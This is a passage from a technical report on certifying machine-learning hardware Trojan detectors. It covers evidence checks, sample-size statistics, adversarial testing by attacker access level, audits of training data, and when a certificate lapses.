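*Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes examining the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. For each, a certification authority specifies the property to establish, the item to examine and the evidence to collect. An accredited laboratory then collects the evidence. The definition of a property such as robustness has to include how the laboratory will make its attacks.

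They illustrate the proposal with a malware detector. The last column of this table adds a possible equivalent for a Trojan detector:

| Part | Check on the malware detector | Result | Equivalent for a Trojan detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for poisoned samples | None found, so it passes | Check the circuits' labels and origins |
| Training process | Look for randomised smoothing and adversarial training | No adversarial training, so it fails | Inspect the training code and run it again |
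| Finished model | Catch more than 95% of adversarial malware | 96% caught, so it passes | Attack the detector with rewritten Trojans |

This detector would be certified if the authority requires only one of the three parts to pass, but not if it requires all three. Anisetti and colleagues do not specify which rule to use. They also allow a separate certificate for each part, which would give a buyer more information than a combined verdict.

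In a later trial of this approach, researchers assessed three malware detectors, including their own, and chose the rule that one pass is enough. All three failed the robustness check on the training process because none used adversarial training, even though the check required adversarial samples to make up only 0.01% of the training data, or about seven samples in the researchers' own training set.

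To pass the robustness check on the finished model, a detector could miss at most 10% of disguised malware. The first two detectors failed because published attacks had hidden 52 of 60 malware samples from the first and 82% from the second. The researchers' own detector, which reads a computer's overall processor, memory, disk and network use, passed without meeting this limit because they reasoned that an attacker would need control of the whole computer to alter those readings. When they altered the readings directly, the detector classified all 100 malware samples as harmless in the worst case.

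Their reasoning may be right for an attacker who edits stored readings, but a malicious program can also change its own use of the processor, disk and network. The researchers call this difficult and did not test it. An assessor should, because Kosasih's cache attack was hidden in a compiler's ordinary work. The trial shows how to organise a certificate, but its robustness certificate depends on an untested judgement.

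The accuracy check had a different weakness. The researchers combined about 10,000 real recordings with 100,000 synthetic ones before splitting the data, so roughly nine in ten test samples were probably synthetic. The program that generated the synthetic recordings had learned from the real ones, presumably including some that ended up in the test set. An assessor of Trojan detectors would face the same problem with near-copies of host circuits.

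### Fixing the terms before the test

Suppose a company buys netlists from outside vendors and its reviewers can check 200 flagged gates in a design with a million gates. The assessment could begin like this:

1. The company and the assessor write down the threat and the intended use. Here the attacker is a core vendor who can change any gate before delivery. The certificate would name the cell libraries, design sizes and kinds of Trojan in the test, and it would exclude changes made later by a foundry.
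2. They set the false-alarm budget. Two hundred flags per million gates is a false positive rate of 0.02%. XGBoost's rate on unfamiliar families, 0.74%, was 37 times too high for these reviewers.
3. They define a miss. For this company, the detector misses a Trojan if none of the Trojan's gates is among those it flags within the budget, since one flagged gate can lead an engineer to the rest.
4. The detector's vendor sets the threshold on separate designs, made with the buyer's cell library and synthesis tools, and then freezes it.
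5. The assessor chooses test circuits from host families that are absent from the detector's training data.

The fifth step requires a complete list of the training circuits and a written rule for deciding which ones belong to the same family. Xiao and colleagues warn that names are not enough to decide this, because two differently named hosts may share a purchased block or a synthesis script. The assessor should therefore also search for large stretches of matching logic.

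Xiao and colleagues recommend publishing the list with each file's host, Trojan, cell library and any repairs, along with the files' digital fingerprints. They left one s38584 netlist out of their experiment because its duplicate wire names meant the circuit could be read in more than one way. That was reasonable, but an assessor who didn't have to record exclusions could also leave out difficult files.

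They also recommend publishing the score for every gate, so that others can change the threshold or the averaging without retraining the model. Detailed records can also reveal shortcuts that a model may have learned. All 30 half-adders (small circuits that add two bits) in their data belonged to a Trojan in a single netlist, so a model could have learned to flag half-adders. Nobody could have checked for this using only an average score. Removing the half-adder feature barely changed the scores.

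### How many test cases are enough?

The zero-failure formula from *PROSAC* also works for ordinary detection tests. If a detector catches all n independent Trojans, the test rules out a miss rate of m, at 95% confidence, when

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For five host families with one Trojan each, the equation gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. A detector that misses almost half of all Trojans could therefore get a perfect score by luck. Larger tests give tighter limits:

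| Independent cases, all caught | Miss rate that remains possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A rule that allows no misses also rejects good detectors. With 299 cases, a detector whose true miss rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would pass only 22% of the time. The assessor could allow one miss in 473 cases or two in 628 and still show a rate under 1%. With two misses allowed in 628 cases, the same detector would pass about 39% of the time.

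If the 96% recall in the example from Anisetti and colleagues came from 100 samples, the true recall could be as low as 91%. The laboratory would need about 1,300 independent samples for a result of 96% to show that the true recall is above 95%.

These figures apply only to independent cases. Putting 60 Trojans into each of five hosts gives 300 cases, but a detector that can't read one host may miss all 60 Trojans in it. A standard correction for such groups is

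effective cases = total cases / [1 + (cases per host − 1) × r]

where r measures how closely results within a host agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.5, the 300 cases are worth about ten, and a perfect score leaves a miss rate of about 26% possible. The same caution applies to power traces, since a thousand recordings from one chip reveal very little about variation between chips.

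False alarms also cluster in particular designs, as R-HTDetector's did in a single netlist, so the assessor should test many clean designs and report how many produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle. If none of 59 independent clean designs exceeds that limit, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of similar designs would.

Trust-Hub has far too few host circuits to support a 1% claim. Language models could generate enough infected circuits, but the assessor would need several sources of Trojans as well as many host circuits.

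### Why a low miss rate doesn't stop a determined attacker

Even a perfect result on 299 cases applies only to Trojans drawn at random from the same population as the test cases. Like a coverage guarantee, it does not hold against an attacker who keeps trying Trojans until one evades detection.

*ATTRITION* showed that a skilled attacker can choose triggers deliberately instead of at random. Testing more random Trojans measures their miss rate more precisely, but doesn't show how much higher the rate is for Trojans with deliberately chosen triggers.

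The assessment therefore needs a separate stage in which specialists attack the frozen detector. They should start with Trojans that it catches and try to make them escape. The assessor has to state what access the attackers have, because a detector that resists outsiders may fail against someone with a copy. One possible set of tests is:

| Attacker's access | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|
| A published description only | A core vendor who has never used the detector |
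| 100 submissions, with "clean" or "Trojan" as the answer | A customer of a checking service |
| 2,500 submissions, with scores | A heavy user of an automated service |
| A complete copy of the detector | A vendor who has downloaded or stolen it |

The two limits roughly match the number of queries *NetDeTox* and *AttackGNN* needed against other hardware-security tools. They are starting points, and an assessor should raise them if attackers could plausibly submit more queries.

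An escape should count only if the altered circuit still does its normal job, the Trojan still does harm when triggered, and the detector misses it under the agreed definition. The laboratory should also record the hours, submissions and extra gates that each escape required. A buyer could then judge whether the detector makes an attack much harder, even if it can't prevent one.

The sample-size arithmetic also applies to this stage, with each attack campaign counting as one case. If five independent teams all fail, the chance that a sixth team of similar skill would succeed could still be as high as 45%. Hundreds of failed submissions by one team don't lower that figure much, because they all depend on the same people and ideas.

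### Checking how the vendor built the detector

Random test cases and attacks are unlikely to activate a backdoor whose marker only its maker knows, so the assessor has to examine the training circuits, their sources and labels, any pretrained model and the training code. Where the original host circuits are available, the assessor also has to verify the labels by checking whether each training circuit is equivalent to its host.

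The laboratory could also retrain the detector from the declared materials and compare the two versions' outputs, which would take little compute for a small model like GNN4TJ. Large differences would need an explanation. Matching outputs would be weaker evidence, since both versions would contain any backdoor that was already in the data.

For detectors that read measurements, the assessor should also inspect the equipment and software that collect them, because an accurate model is little use if an attacker can tamper with the readings before they reach it. Anisetti and colleagues make a similar point about the programs that gather data for a malware detector.

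### Who keeps the tests, and who pays?

The test circuits have to stay secret until the assessment is over, or the vendor could train its detector on them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the circuits for faults like those Krieg found in Trust-Hub. The assessor could publish digital fingerprints of the secret files beforehand, have a second laboratory audit them, and release the circuits once they are no longer used in assessments.

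A secret test becomes less reliable with repeated attempts. A detector with a miss rate just above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test by luck. If a vendor submits 20 such detectors, each tested on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Reusing the same cases saves money, but the vendor gradually learns what is in them. The certificate should therefore list every attempt, including failures.

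Deciding what to keep secret after the test is harder. Buyers need to know which Trojans a detector misses, but a dishonest core vendor could use the same list. As a compromise, the assessor could publish the miss rate for each broad type of Trojan and give the circuits that escaped detection only to the detector's developer and to buyers with a legitimate need. Cullen and colleagues recommend similar limits on access to robustness certificates.

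If a specialist needed two days to build and check each case, preparing 299 cases would take about 600 working days before any attacks began. Laboratories could share the cases between assessments but would have to replace them as they became known.

A detector vendor who chooses and pays the laboratory may look for a lenient one. Under AS6171, the party requesting the test, which can be a buyer, supplies the parts. A group of buyers could similarly pay for detector assessments, or vendors could pay a certification authority that assigns the laboratory. Chip vendors in the Japanese interviews were reluctant, so voluntary certification might attract few customers unless large buyers insisted on it.

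### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate should apply to one version of a detector, with its threshold and settings. Retraining can improve detection of new Trojans while making the detector worse at catching old ones. The ISO/IEC draft therefore requires developers to test a continually learning network on both the earlier and the updated data. Anisetti and colleagues likewise argue that certification has to continue as a model changes.

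Some changes need only a partial retest. If a vendor moves the same model to different hardware, the laboratory could rerun a sample of the old circuits and check that the answers match the earlier ones. A new threshold would require the laboratory to recalculate the results from the stored scores and repeat the attacks. A retrained model should go through the whole assessment again, with some new host families.

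A certificate can also go out of date even if the detector doesn't change. The buyer may adopt a new cell library, somebody may leak the model, or researchers may publish a working attack. Any of these should suspend the affected part of the certificate until the laboratory has run new tests. A leaked model, for example, would invalidate any claim that depended on limiting an attacker's submissions, but not the results on ordinary Trojans.

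A certificate still needs a fixed expiry date because attackers don't disclose when they succeed. The ISO/IEC draft ties the frequency of checks to the risk and requires regular tests on data from actual use. For Trojan detectors, such data would show how many false alarms reviewers face but almost nothing about misses, since nobody knows which accepted designs contain a Trojan. A buyer could add new test Trojans to the routine workload, with safeguards to keep them out of products, and suspend the certificate if the detector missed more than it did in the original assessment.
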